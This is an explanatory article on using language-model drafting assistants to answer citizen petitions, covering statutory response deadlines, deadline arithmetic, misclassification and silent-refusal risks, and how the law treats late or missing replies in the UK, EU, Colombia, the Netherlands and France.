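# AI-drafted replies to citizen petitions: legal deadlines, uncertainty and escalation to a human

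## Petitions, response deadlines and AI drafting

A petition, broadly, is any request, complaint or question that a person sends to a public body and that the body has a duty to answer. It can be anything from a document with ten thousand signatures to a two-line email about a missed payment. The body must usually reply by a response deadline. To keep up with the mail, some of which petitioners now write with AI too, public bodies have begun to use drafting assistants, which are language-model systems that write a proposed reply for an official to check and send. According to DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*, a public record from the UK's Department for Education, the department expects drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes a letter to about one. That estimate doesn't include the time someone needs to read the draft, and in other offices the letter may decide whether a person can pay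 the rent.

### Rights, deadlines and targets

A constitutional right to petition does not always include a right to an answer. The United States is the clearest example. In *We the People Foundation v. United States* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against citizens who had sent officials hundreds of questions about taxes, privacy and war powers and had received, they alleged, "total silence". The Supreme Court had already held, in 1979 and 1984, that the First Amendment does not oblige the government to listen or respond.

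The citizens argued that English and colonial governments had considered petitions more or less formally since the 13th century, so people in 1791 would have understood the right to include some kind of answer. Scholars who disagree read the text literally, since it protects a right "to petition" and doesn't mention a reply, and they doubt that the framers meant to adopt every old practice. The court left the dispute open because precedent bound it. Judge Rogers, concurring, noted that nobody had presented this history to the Supreme Court in the 1984 case. The American rule is settled, but by decisions that never addressed the best argument against it. Colombia, by contrast, treats a prompt answer as part of the right.

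A statutory deadline is a time limit that legislation sets, whether or not a constitution mentions petitions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), on public access to EU documents, sets a typical one. Article 7, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Processing of initial applications* (2001), gives an institution 15 working days to release the requested document or give written reasons for refusing.

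A government sets administrative targets for itself, through instructions or service standards. Examples include India's 21-day limit for public grievances and the service-level times that DfE hopes to shorten. Missing a target may worsen a manager's statistics, but missing a statutory deadline can give the petitioner a legal remedy. Many offices work under both, so their software has to track the two dates separately.

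### The parts of a legal clock

Response deadlines often don't run from the event one would expect. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, an applicant sent a request for documents on 14 December 2007. The Commission received it on 17 December and first answered on 5 February. Under Article 7, the deadline runs from the date the request is registered, not the date it is sent or received. This gives an institution some control over its own deadline, since the time before registration doesn't count.

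Some events pause a deadline. A body that needs a missing document may be able to suspend the response period until the petitioner supplies it. British employment law has a more complex pause, which Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) turned into a program in *Time as Structure*. The deadline there applies to the claimant, who has three months to bring a claim. The period stops running when the claimant contacts the conciliation service and resumes when the service issues a certificate, after which the claimant always has at least one month left. The pause applies only if the claimant first contacted the service within the original three months.

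The power to extend a deadline is separate, and the law has to say who holds it. In exceptional cases, EU institutions may give themselves another 15 working days if they notify the applicant in advance. In another complaint to the European Ombudsman, the applicant accepted the Commission's apology for its workload but insisted on this duty to give notice. The notice is an interim reply, sent before the deadline, that gives the reason for the delay and a new date. It does not answer the petition, so the petitioner is still owed a reply on the merits that deals with every point raised, whether or not it grants the request. A drafting assistant can produce interim replies with almost no effort, so an office that measures only punctuality could be tempted to send many of them.

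The consequences of missing a deadline vary considerably. Lexaris' *Treatment of initial applications* covers one EU agency's access rules, under which failure to reply in time is enough to entitle the applicant to take the request further. Elsewhere, the petitioner may complain to an ombudsman or go to court, and some countries penalise silence or give it a legal meaning.

Officials were giving less complete replies to meet deadlines long before they had language models. In *Editorial charter and grant agreement for the European Newsroom* (2022), a published exchange over one request for documents, a Commission department proposed a cap of 15 documents and gave the applicant three working days to respond. If the applicant did not reply, the department would itself narrow the request to what it could handle in 30 working days.

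### One petition, step by step

Suppose Ms Hale, who lives in an English town, emails her council on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Her housing benefit, which helps with her rent, has stopped. She asks why, when it will resume and whether she has to pay anything back. A clerk registers the email on Monday 8 December. Suppose too that the law gives the council 15 working days from registration to reply.

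At intake, software copies the petitioner's name, address and message into a case record, and it can make mistakes. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs a tool that sorts incoming mail but writes no replies. The FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* identifies incorrect names and email addresses as the tool's key risk. If the address is wrong, a good reply can go to a stranger while the record shows the case as answered.

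A model then classifies the petition. It might mistake Ms Hale's email for a general question about benefit rules when she is disputing a decision about her own money. Errors at this step are common. FCDO reports an accuracy of roughly 0.6 for the model that sorts its emails by type, up from about 0.34 for the older one, and staff can overwrite the result.

The petition type determines the deadline, which here is 31 December. A program that counts from the email's date and skips only weekends gives 26 December. Counting from registration instead gives 29 December, and also skipping Christmas Day and Boxing Day gives 31 December. Both wrong dates are too early, so they would make the council hurry unnecessarily. A table of another region's holidays could just as easily produce a date that is too late.

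The assistant then looks for rules and past replies that fit the case and passes them to the model with the email, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The Department for Transport's drafting tool does this with internal policy databases, according to Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026). The danger is that the sources may be out of date. The files that DfE lists for building and testing its tool include briefing packs from October 2022 and August 2023.

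A model may well miss that a rule has changed. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could identify which version of a Chinese law was in force on a given date, with no documents to consult. The best model got about 61% right, and most of the wrong answers named the correct law but the wrong version. An office therefore needs to store each rule with the dates when it applied.

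When a model writes the draft, its likely failure is to invent a reason. DfE's tool guards against this by returning "Sorry this information is not available within the briefing pack" when a query falls outside the pack's topics. That guard would not help Ms Hale, because her question is on topic but the reason her payments stopped is in her own file, which no briefing pack contains. A model that has only the general rules may give the most common reason, perhaps a missing payslip, as though it were hers.

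An official checks the draft. At the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), a member of staff reviews every draft and remains responsible for the final content, according to Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*. A quick reading of this sort involves much less than handling the whole case, and it is open to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The missing-payslip story reads well, so an official will find out that it is false only by opening Ms Hale's file.

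The last step is sending the reply. DfE staff accept a draft, paste it into a new email and add the address by hand. If the council's system closes a case when the official accepts the draft, a distracted official could forget to send it. Ms Hale would then get no letter, but the council's records would show nothing wrong.

### Why ordinary code should count the days

Cheap models miscount days, which is a reason to keep them away from deadlines. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven small or low-cost models on calendar problems that included business-day counts. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best model, GPT-5-nano, got 73% exactly right on the more natural wording, and the test left out regional holidays. This reason weakens as models improve. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 correctly counted the days between two events in a court case 98% of the time.

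The same model did far worse when it had to apply a legal time limit to the facts. It scored about 60% on two such tasks, and about 70% with extended reasoning. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77% and 83% without extended reasoning, on 180 and 109 cases of Chinese law. So knowing which rule applies and which event starts the period is harder than the counting itself.

A model can also calculate a deadline correctly and still state the wrong answer. Zhyrko and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 seven questions from real British employment judgments about whether a claim was in time. In two of its answers, the working showed that the claim was late, but the stated verdict was that it was in time. Seven answers are too few to estimate an error rate.

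Their alternative was to have a model extract the dates from the judgment and have code do the calculation. They tested it with a small, locally run model on 427 variants of the same seven questions, made by shifting the dismissal date. On the variants that both methods answered, the split method was right 90.2% of the time and the model alone 61.2%. But the split method abstained on a third of the variants, and if those count as errors, it was right 60.4% of the time and the model alone 64.6%. Nearly all the difficulty was in finding the event that starts the deadline period.

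A petition office mostly avoids that problem, because the starting event is a registration date in its own database, so nobody has to extract it from a judgment. The code needs a list of holidays and a table with one row for each petition type, giving the starting event, the length of the period, the unit (calendar or working days) and the rules on pauses and extensions. If W(s, n) is the nth working day after the starting date s, a limit of 15 working days falls on W(s, 15). A pause of p working days moves it to W(s, 15 + p), and an extension of 15 working days then moves it to W(s, 30 + p).

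Periods counted in calendar days need one more step when they end on a day off. *Closing the Loop* (2026) writes out in formal logic the German rule that a deadline falling on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday moves to the next working day, with holidays set by jurisdiction. The program can then prove that no deadline comes before its starting event. The holiday list also affects periods counted in working days. Fifteen working days from 19 April 2022 end on 10 May for an office that skips only weekends, but on 11 May for the EU institutions, which close for Europe Day on 9 May.

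The model then only has to supply the petition type. If it picks the wrong type, the code will calculate the wrong deadline, and FCDO's figure of 0.6 suggests this would happen often. A simple safeguard is to use the earliest deadline among the plausible types until an official confirms one. The table can also be wrong. When a legal professional tried the tool that Zhyrko and colleagues released, it counted one deadline from the date of a decision, although the statute counts from notification. But anyone can inspect the table for mistakes, and correcting one fixes it for every later case.

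### Error, doubt and silence

A material error is one that could change what the petitioner does or receives. Giving Ms Hale the wrong last day to appeal is material because she may lose the money for good, whereas misspelling her street in the body of the letter is not.

One protection is abstention, where a model declines to answer because it is unsure and says so in its output. Models rarely abstain on their own. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) put questions about British government services to 11 models and found abstention rates between 0% and 1.6%, even counting refusals and answers that merely disputed the question. The government's website did answer these questions, so a low rate is not a fault in itself, but the quality of the models' answers varied widely and they almost never flagged the bad ones. The researchers describe the harm to someone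 who trusts a wrong answer as "likely invisible".

Calibration is how well a model's confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 drafts it marks 90% certain will be correct. An office must test calibration on its own mail before using the scores to decide which drafts need more than a light check. The assistant escalates those cases, which means it passes the petition to an official who handles it in full.

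Silent refusal is harder to see. A petition goes unanswered, is closed without a reply on the merits, or gets a deliberately thin answer, and nobody learns that help was withheld. FCDO's tool shows how this could happen unintentionally. One of its models marks emails as needing no response, either because the language is offensive or because they ask no policy question. Its accuracy in testing was 0.9. The mailbox receives about 30,540 emails a month, so the same error rate in use would mean about 3,000 wrong labels a month, counting both emails wrongly marked as needing no response and emails wrongly marked as needing one. Microsoft's content filter can also block the models from returning a useful result on sensitive text, and the tool then classes the email as offensive. FCDO staff review emails after the sorting, but in an office that skipped that review, a furious but valid complaint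 from Ms Hale could go unanswered.

An office that installs a drafting assistant must decide how much accuracy to give up to meet a deadline, and whether an interim reply would serve the petitioner better than a hasty answer. It must also decide which petitions to send to an official in full, knowing that every escalation takes time from other cases. And it needs a way to audit the results, because a petitioner who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain. Audits depend on which records the office keeps. The CPS audits its tool regularly but deletes the generated text once the correspondence is complete. This protects privacy, but nobody can later compare the draft with the letter that was sent.

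## Colombia: a fundamental right to a prompt answer on the merits

Article 23 of Colombia's Constitution gives every person the right to present respectful petitions to the authorities "and to obtain prompt resolution". The constitutional text therefore includes the duty to answer that American courts declined to read into the First Amendment. Colombia's Congress set out the details in *Ley 1755 de 2015* (2015), or Law 1755, after the Constitutional Court had reviewed the bill article by article in *Sentencia C-951/14* (2014).

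The right is easy to use. A petitioner needs no lawyer and pays nothing. They don't have to mention Article 23 either, because the law treats almost any approach to an authority as a petition. The bill would have let children petition on their own only before bodies that protect or educate them, but the Court removed that limit.

### Three deadlines and one extension

Article 14 of Law 1755 sets a general deadline and two special ones. A consultation here means a request for the body's opinion or advice on a matter it is responsible for.

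| Type of petition | Deadline | Maximum with an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Documents or information | 10 working days | 20 working days |
| Consultation | 30 working days | 60 working days |
| Anything else | 15 working days | 30 working days |

The statute gives these periods simply in "days". In *Sentencia T-230/20* (2020), the Corte Constitucional counted the 10-day and 15-day periods in working days. It didn't specify the unit for consultations, but Article 14 uses the same word for all three periods. A special law can set a different period for a particular subject.

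To get an extension, the body must send an interim reply before the original deadline, and the new period can be at most double the original. The Court accepts extensions only in exceptional cases, when the body has sufficient reasons for being unable to answer in time. An assistant that sent everyone an extension notice on the fourteenth day would break this rule, even if the notices met the formal requirements.

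A backlog probably does not excuse a late reply. In C-951 the Court compared its treatment of two pension agencies in crisis. In 2003 it allowed Cajanal four calendar months to answer pension claims on the merits, a figure it took from a pension decree. Ten years later it was stricter with Colpensiones, which had inherited a mass of unanswered petitions. It kept the deadlines and treated late replies as violations, but gave the agency until 31 December 2013 to comply with the resulting court orders. So an office that is waiting for a drafting assistant to clear its backlog may get more time before it is sanctioned, but it is violating petitioners' rights in the meantime.

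### Incomplete, misdirected and urgent petitions

If a petition lacks something the body needs, the body has 10 days to ask for it. The petitioner then has up to a month to supply it and can request up to another month. The response period stops during this time and resumes the day after the missing papers arrive. If they never arrive, the body may close the case, but only by issuing a reasoned decision and notifying the petitioner of it personally. The petitioner can ask the body to reconsider or can file the petition again. If software closed such cases automatically after a month, with no decision or notice, the body would be refusing petitions without telling the petitioners.

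The body may not call a petition incomplete because it lacks documents that are unnecessary or already in the body's files. A drafting assistant that can see the incoming email but not the case file may well ask for a certificate the office already has, and the petitioner will lose time on a request that the law forbids.

An authority that receives a written petition outside its powers has five days to tell the petitioner, forward the petition to the right authority and send the petitioner a copy of the referral. The full response period then starts the day after the second authority receives the petition. A model that wrongly classifies a petition as outside the authority's powers can therefore delay review of its substance by a week or more.

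Authorities must give priority to a petition for recognition of a fundamental right when delay would cause irreparable harm, but the petitioner must offer some proof of the risk. If someone's life or physical integrity is in imminent danger for reasons of health or safety, a reply at the ordinary deadline, on day 15, would be too late. The authority must take urgent measures at once and process the petition separately. Petitions that journalists make for their work also get priority.

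When more than 10 people send similar petitions for information, in the general interest or for consultation, the body may write a single answer. It publishes that answer in a widely read newspaper and on its website, and gives copies to those who ask. The headnotes to C-951 refer to a reply to everyone who petitioned, so a notice that petitioners must find themselves may not be enough. The rule also doesn't cover individual claims. A model that groups similar emails could easily put one person's stopped payment in with 40 general complaints about payments, and the shared answer would not address that person's payment.

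### A Facebook message as a petition

On 6 June 2018, Christian Joaqui Tapia sent a Facebook message to the water company in Popayán, a mostly state-owned utility, asking for copies of the licence and the traffic plan for some roadworks. The company replied that evening, promising to be in touch. On 28 June, after the deadline of 10 working days had passed, it told him to file his request at its offices or by email, saying its social media accounts were only for information.

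In T-230 the Corte Constitucional held that the company had violated the petitioner's right. Because the company chose to leave direct messages switched on, it had opened a two-way channel and had to process the petitions it received there. It was also responsible for passing the message to the right department. The company objected that its page lacked Facebook's verification badge and that the petitioner had given no reasons for his request. The Court rejected both points, since the page was recognisably the company's and a body can't refuse a petition for lack of reasons.

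The petitioner's identity was harder to establish because the message came from a law firm's account. The Court accepted the full name, identity number and contact details at the end of the message, and noted that a request for public documents requires less proof of identity than one for sensitive personal data. If details are missing, the body receiving the petition should ask for them.

The right doesn't cover opinions, congratulations and suggestions, which need no reply, or filings in a court case, which follow the court's own procedure. A body may also reject a disrespectful petition, but the Court reads that power narrowly so that officials can't avoid their duty by calling a complaint rude. In doubtful cases, the body should choose the interpretation that favours the petitioner. The British FCDO's triage tool, which labels emails with offensive language as needing no response, would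 be risky in Colombia unless an official confirmed each label.

### Four elements and a test for each

C-951 identifies four elements at the core of the right: making the petition, a prompt resolution, an answer on the merits and notification. An office can check a draft against each one.

The authority must first accept the petition and process it, so the draft should not tell the petitioner to send it again through another channel or to justify asking. The checker should also compare the draft with the original message, including attachments, because an intake form may have dropped part of the message. Under Article 15, an authority that uses a standard form must still address points the petitioner raised outside it.

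Code can check promptness by comparing the planned sending date with the deadline. An interim reply passes if it will go out before the original deadline and gives both a real reason for the delay and a new date within the legal maximum.

The answer on the merits takes the most work. The Court requires it to be clear, which means easy to understand, and precise, which means it addresses the request directly, without irrelevant information or evasive formulas. It must also be congruent, covering everything the petitioner asked, and "consequent", which means that if the petition belongs to an existing case, the reply must take account of that case rather than treat the question as new. To test a draft, the checker lists every request in the petition and marks the sentence that grants it, refuses it with a reason or otherwise answers it. If any request has no such sentence, the draft isn't ready.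 The checker then reads the draft against the case history.

Suppose Ms Hale, whose housing benefit stopped, had written to a Colombian office. Two days before the deadline, a model might produce a courteous letter explaining that benefit depends on income and household size and that the office reviews awards regularly. The letter is clear, but it doesn't answer her questions about why her payments stopped, when they will resume and whether she owes anything. It also ignores the decision that stopped the payments. In C-951, the Corte Constitucional recalled earlier rulings against abstract and overly brief replies, and one against an illegible reply. Replying on time doesn't cure any of these faults, because promptness and an answer on the merits are separate elements of the right and the office owes both. The office still has two days to send a proper answer. If it closes the case instead,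 it will breach the right when the deadline passes.

Notification is the last element. The petitioner must learn what the body decided, even if the reply only says that another authority is responsible. The body needs a record of delivery to the right address. In T-230 the Court allowed one excuse, treating a failure to deliver as force majeure if the petitioner's social media account no longer exists.

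None of these checks tests whether the answer is true. A letter that wrongly blamed a missing payslip could still be clear, precise and congruent. The gap is smaller for public information, because T-230 repeats a constitutional duty to supply complete, accurate and up-to-date information. Consultations are more worrying, because someone who acts on a model's bad advice may have little recourse. The public body isn't bound by its opinion, and the petitioner can't appeal against it.

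### The tutela

The tutela is a fast court action under Article 86 of the Constitution for the immediate protection of fundamental rights. Anyone can bring one, in person or through someone else. The Constitutional Court regards it as the only suitable and effective judicial remedy for the right of petition. Mr Joaqui Tapia filed his on 6 July 2018. On 23 July a municipal judge ordered the company to answer within 48 hours, and the Constitutional Court later upheld that order. An authority that ignores such an order risks penalties for contempt.

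A petitioner has to wait until the response period has run out before going to court, because the Court treats the deadline as the maximum time the body may take. Outside the courts, municipal ombudsmen, the Procuraduría (the inspector general's office) and the Defensoría del Pueblo (the national ombudsman) must assist anyone who asks, and they accept petitions that other bodies have refused.

The tutela protects the right to an answer, which the Court has long distinguished from any right to the thing requested. A judge can order an agency to decide a pension claim, but a dispute over whether the agency decided it correctly normally goes to the slower administrative courts, unless the petitioner faces irreparable harm. Colombian law therefore protects petitioners better against silence and evasion than against a direct, confident and wrong reply, which a drafting assistant can easily produce.

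### A document request with the wrong deadline

Suppose Mr Rojas emails a city planning office on Tuesday 1 September 2026. He asks to "consult" the inspection report on the retaining wall behind his house and to receive a copy. The request is easy to misread in Spanish because Article 13 of Law 1755 uses the verb *consultar* for looking at documents and the noun *consultas* for requests for an opinion. The model classifies his email as a consultation because of the verb.

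The software counts 30 working days, skips the public holiday on 12 October and shows a deadline of Wednesday 14 October. But the petitioner asked for a document, so the correct deadline is 10 working days after receipt, Tuesday 15 September. From 16 September to 14 October, the office's screen will show the case as on time when it is late.

From 16 September the law treats the request as accepted. The office can no longer refuse to hand over the report, and it has three working days, until Friday 18 September, to supply the copy. If an official notices the mistake on 1 October, it is too late to extend the deadline, because the office had to give notice of an extension by 15 September. A refusal on 14 October, however well reasoned, would come four weeks after the office lost the power to refuse. Mr Rojas can bring a tutela as soon as the 10 days are over, and the responsible official may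 face disciplinary action.

The rule on silence has no exception for confidential papers, yet Article 24 of the same law protects medical records and other private information. If the report included a neighbour's medical details, the office would face a conflict it could have avoided by answering on time.

Using the earliest deadline among the plausible petition types would have given 15 September. This rule also helps with petitions that mix types. If Mr Rojas had asked for both the report and the office's opinion on the wall, the safest course would have been to send the report within 10 working days and treat the opinion separately, with its own deadline.

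### A judge who used ChatGPT

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional considered what happens when AI writes part of an official decision. The dispute began with a petition in August 2022, when a mother asked her autistic son's health insurer to exempt him from fees for his care. She also asked it to cover transport to his therapy, a request she said it never answered. She brought a tutela and won. In January 2023 a second judge upheld the ruling on appeal, using ChatGPT 3.5 to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted" (quoted from the case in Ámbito Jurídico, 2024).

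The Constitutional Court worried about whether a judge or a machine had decided the case, and whether the reasons were genuine or the product of AI errors and bias. It upheld the decision as valid because the judge had reached it before using ChatGPT. The judge first stated a position, identified the constitutional rules and the relevant precedent, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the child's care, and then put questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into the judgment. The Court was satisfied on privacy because the judge had kept personal data out of the questions, but it found that the judge had fallen short on transparency and responsibility.

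The Court did not ban such tools, but it told judges and court staff to follow twelve principles, including transparency, verification, human control and a rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It also gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance.

These orders apply to the judicial branch, so they don't directly bind officials who answer petitions. Their reasoning may still apply to these officials, since Colombian administrative procedure also follows the principle of due process. That would be a problem for drafting assistants, because the judge's ruling stood on the ground that the judge had decided before using the model, while the official gets involved only after the model has written a draft. If the official only checks the draft lightly, it is hard to say that a person decided first.

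However, the comparison with a court is weaker for the many petitions that ask only for a copy or an office's opening hours, because who writes the reply doesn't affect anyone's rights. The argument from T-323 is much stronger when the reply grants or denies a benefit. In those cases, an office could require the official to record the outcome and the main reason before the model drafts the reply. The tool would then save less time, but the model would supply only the wording.

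Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, discusses T-323 and asks who is responsible for an error in an AI-drafted judgment, the judge who signs it or the maker of the program. Law 1755 partly settles this question for petitions. Article 31 makes it a disciplinary offence for public servants to neglect petitions, miss deadlines or disregard petitioners' rights, with no exception for officials who relied on software.

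More recent measures address the subject indirectly. In 2026 the Supreme Court fined a lawyer over non-existent rulings in an AI-assisted appeal, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica*. *Proyecto de Ley número 102 de 2026 Cámara* (Gaceta del Congreso, 2026), a bill that a member of Congress filed that July, would promote the responsible use of AI in state procedures. Colombian courts may not yet have ruled directly on a petition reply written by a model. If such a case arises, the existing tests in C-951 apply, because they concern the reply and not how it was written.

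The closest official guidance is probably the transparency standards for state algorithms that the Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo (2025) issued in October 2025 under an order from the Constitutional Court. Their preamble starts from the rights of petition and access to public information, including the right to a prompt answer within the legal deadline. A petitioner can use those rights to ask whether a model wrote a reply and what the official checked. This counts as a request for information, which the office has 10 working days to answer.

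## The Netherlands and France: what happens when no answer comes

A Colombian petitioner who hears nothing can bring a tutela and get a court order for a reply. Dutch law instead makes the authority pay for each day it is late, provided the applicant has first demanded a decision in writing. French law treats silence as a decision, sometimes an approval and often a refusal. In the Netherlands and France, the consequence of a late reply depends on the type of petition, so an office that misclassifies a petition will also misjudge what happens if it answers late.

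### The Dutch penalty, day by day

Under the General Administrative Law Act (Awb, as reprinted by the accounting firm KPMG), an authority must decide on an application within the period set by a specific statute or, if there is none, within a reasonable time. That reasonable time normally ends eight weeks after the application arrives. The authority can take longer if it sends an interim reply within the eight weeks and names a reasonable new date. Where a statute sets the period, the authority must also warn the applicant of a delay, but nothing in the Act makes that warning extend the deadline. The decision period pauses while the applicant supplies missing papers and during any delay the applicant caused or agreed to in writing.

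Missing the deadline costs the authority nothing by itself. The applicant must send a written notice of default, which tells the authority that it is late. After two weeks' grace, the authority owes the applicant €23 a day for the first 14 days, €35 a day for the next 14 and €45 a day for the last 14. For d penalty days, the total is:

- 23d, up to day 14
- 322 + 35(d − 14), from day 15 to day 28
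- 812 + 45(d − 28), from day 29 to day 42

The maximum is therefore €1,442. The government indexes the amounts and apparently last raised them in 2019 (Staatscourant, *Wet dwangsom en beroep bij niet tijdig beslissen (algemene versie)*, 2019). *Tijdelijk buitenwerking stellen van bestuurlijke dwangsomregeling in de WIA* (Nederlandse orde van advocaten, 2026), an opinion by a committee of the Dutch Bar, gives the same maximum.

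Suppose the deadline is Monday 2 November 2026 and the authority decides 30 days late, on 2 December. If it receives the notice of default on 3 November, the penalty starts on 17 November. The authority then owes €357 for 15 penalty days, or €392 for 16 if the day of the decision counts. Without a notice, it owes nothing. The penalty for 30 days would be €902, but the authority would have to decide about 44 days late to owe that much.

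After the two-week grace period, the applicant can also appeal directly to a court. In one such case the Rechtbank Midden-Nederland (2024), a district court, gave the authority two weeks to decide and set a further penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000. The Bar committee describes those amounts as usual. The appeal doesn't stop the first penalty.

Under these rates, another day of delay costs €45 on day 42 and nothing on day 43, unless a court has stepped in. Software that ranked a backlog by the next day's penalty would therefore put the people who had waited longest at the bottom. Any escalation rule that uses the penalty as its cost of delay has the same problem.

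### Petitions without a penalty

The penalty applies when an authority is late in deciding an application or an objection to an earlier decision. A complaint about an official's conduct, such as rudeness on the phone, falls under a separate chapter of the Awb. The authority has six weeks to handle the complaint, or ten if a complaints committee advises, and can extend either deadline by four weeks. It pays no penalty if it takes longer, but the complainant can go to an ombudsman.

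In its case-law bulletin of 30 January, Rechtspraak (2026) reported a Council of State case in which the authority had labelled the appellant a "frequent writer". The authority still issued decisions on his requests for enforcement, mostly refusals, but answered his complaints with a standard message. A drafting assistant that used this office's old letters as examples would probably reproduce this difference in treatment.

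The Netherlands has also removed some applications from the scheme. The penalty stopped applying to freedom-of-information requests in October 2016. A minister later told the lower house of parliament that this was to prevent misuse. It stopped applying to asylum applications in April 2025, although courts could still impose their own penalties. In June 2026 the social affairs minister proposed suspending it for applications under the WIA, the main disability benefit law.

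### French silence as acceptance or refusal

French authorities should in principle answer a request within two months. Since a law of 12 November 2013, silence after that has in principle meant acceptance, according to ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts.

The exceptions are very wide. The lawyers' site avocat.fr lists five groups of requests for which silence means refusal:

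- requests for something other than an individual decision
- requests outside any procedure that legislation provides for, together with complaints and administrative appeals
- financial requests, except for some social security cases that a decree names
- requests from public employees to their employer
- other cases that the government sets by decree

The site gives a total of several hundred exceptions. A French Sénat paper on a bill to amend the scheme praises the general principle but criticises the exceptions for weakening it and the law for becoming harder to understand. The rule for complaints, however, is clear. In an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the government confirmed that two months' silence is a refusal and that the 2013 law did not change this.

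Legifrance's *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration* (2020) requires an acknowledgement of receipt that gives petitioners the date on which silence will count as a decision and the contact details of the service in charge. The acknowledgement must also state whether silence will mean acceptance or refusal, as the government explained in another answer to the Assemblée nationale. If software writes this notice based on a model's classification of the petition, an error could leave someone expecting approval on the day the law treats the request as refused.

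Dutch law treats silence as acceptance only where a specific statute provides for it. In those cases, if the authority misses the deadline, the application is granted automatically, and this replaces the penalty. The authority must announce the approval within two weeks. It then has six weeks to add conditions or withdraw the approval, but only to prevent serious harm to the public interest. It must compensate for any damage this causes.

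### A petition lost in the triage queue

If a triage model labels an email "no response needed" and nobody looks at it again, the result depends on the country and the type of petition.

| Petition | Effect of silence | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch application for a decision | Stays open, with a penalty only after a notice of default | The applicant |
| Dutch complaint about conduct | Stays open, with no penalty | The complainant |
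| French request under the general rule | Approval after two months | The applicant, or anyone the approval harms |
| French complaint, or most financial requests | Refusal after two months | The petitioner |

The Dutch notice of default often arrives in the same mailbox as the application, so the same model may discard it too. The penalty can then reach its maximum without the office knowing that the case exists. The Bar committee suggests automating these notices, because a clerk can check the registration system for missed deadlines without making a legal judgement. That works only if the system still holds a record of the petition. An office would therefore do well to register every email before a model sorts it, and to search discarded mail for notices of default.

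Ms Hale, whose housing benefit stopped, would do worse in France than in the Netherlands. Her email is a complaint about money, so in France two months of silence would count as a refusal unless one of the social security exceptions applied. She could challenge the refusal in court, but no official would have considered her case or given reasons she could dispute. In the Netherlands, a lost application remains pending. *Wet dwangsom*, guidance from the Dutch Legal Aid Board (Raad voor Rechtsbijstand), treats the old idea of a "fictitious refusal" as obsolete.

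Silent acceptance protects the petitioner better, but it can shift the harm to other people. If the lost email asked for a permit, the neighbours may have to live with an approval that nobody examined.

### Do penalties protect citizens?

In the explanatory memorandum to their bill, *Memorie van toelichting*, Wolfsen and Luchtenveld presented the Dutch penalty as a more effective remedy against slow decisions. The Bar committee adds that the money serves as compensation and as recognition that the authority has denied people something they were entitled to. The committee infers this from the fact that the authority pays the applicant. The Council of State disagrees and regards the penalty as an incentive to decide on time.

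Penalties for late decisions have failed as an incentive at the UWV, the agency that runs disability benefits. Excluding those imposed by courts, its penalties for late decisions on first applications rose from €4.8 million in 2021 to €14.66 million in 2025. For objections to its decisions, they rose from €0.5 million to €10.36 million. Until late 2025, the UWV gave applicants who went to court, where the penalties are higher, priority over those who had only sent a notice of default. It now handles cases in order of arrival. This is fairer to people who can't sue, but it means that even a court penalty no longer speeds up a case. In May 2026, a court in The Hague concluded that the UWV had knowingly chosen to leave people in uncertainty and accept the cost.

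The immigration service has a similar problem. Its penalties for 2025 totalled €79 million, according to *Vragen van het lid De Vos (JA21)* (De Vos and Van den Brink, 2026), an exchange between a member of parliament and the asylum minister. The service told the minister that penalty proceedings do not speed up its work.

The UWV's backlog comes from a shortage of insurance doctors, which a fine can't fix. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about how penalties affect offices where the delay is in writing letters. In those offices, a penalty might well push the authority to act, and a drafting assistant would give it an easy way to do so. The Bar committee also doubts that suspending the penalty would save much, because it expects more applicants to go to court instead.

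The argument against penalties is that they may reward hasty refusals. Any decision, right or wrong, stops the penalty, and an overworked official may find it easier to refuse for lack of evidence than to ask for the evidence. The *Rapport Monitor Wet dwangsom*, an official review of the penalty law, covers decision quality and an increase in negative decisions in separate sections of its chapter on the law's effects. Language models make hasty refusals more tempting because they can produce a refusal with plausible reasons in seconds.

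However, a refused applicant can object, and a late decision on the objection also brings a penalty, as the UWV's figures show. A hasty refusal therefore saves the authority money mainly when the applicant gives up. People who struggle most with official letters are probably the most likely to give up, so an office that uses a drafting assistant should watch its refusal rate in the last days before a deadline.

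### When a reply is a legal decision

The Dutch penalty and the right to object both depend on whether the petitioner is entitled to a decision. Under the Awb, a decision is a public authority's written ruling that has legal effect under public law. A reply that only gives information, such as an explanation of a rule or the state of a case, is not a decision.

A letter can read like a refusal without being an official decision. In a case reported in the 16 January bulletin of Rechtspraak (2026), a foundation emailed someone to say that they did not qualify for one of its homes. A Rotterdam judge held that the foundation was not a public authority, because no law gave it the power to decide on such applications.

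A drafting assistant can also easily make the opposite mistake and put a decision in a letter meant only to inform. If the council writes to Ms Hale, "Your benefit stopped on 1 December because we had no payslip", it is informing her of an earlier decision. If she has asked for the payments to resume and the council adds, "We will not restart them", it has probably refused an application. The official who checks the draft should look for any sentence that grants, refuses, changes or ends an entitlement. A letter with such a sentence needs proper reasons and an explanation of how to object, and the official must have the power to make that decision.

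### Does the official who signs really decide?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are unlawful unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. For a public authority, the realistic option is usually a law.

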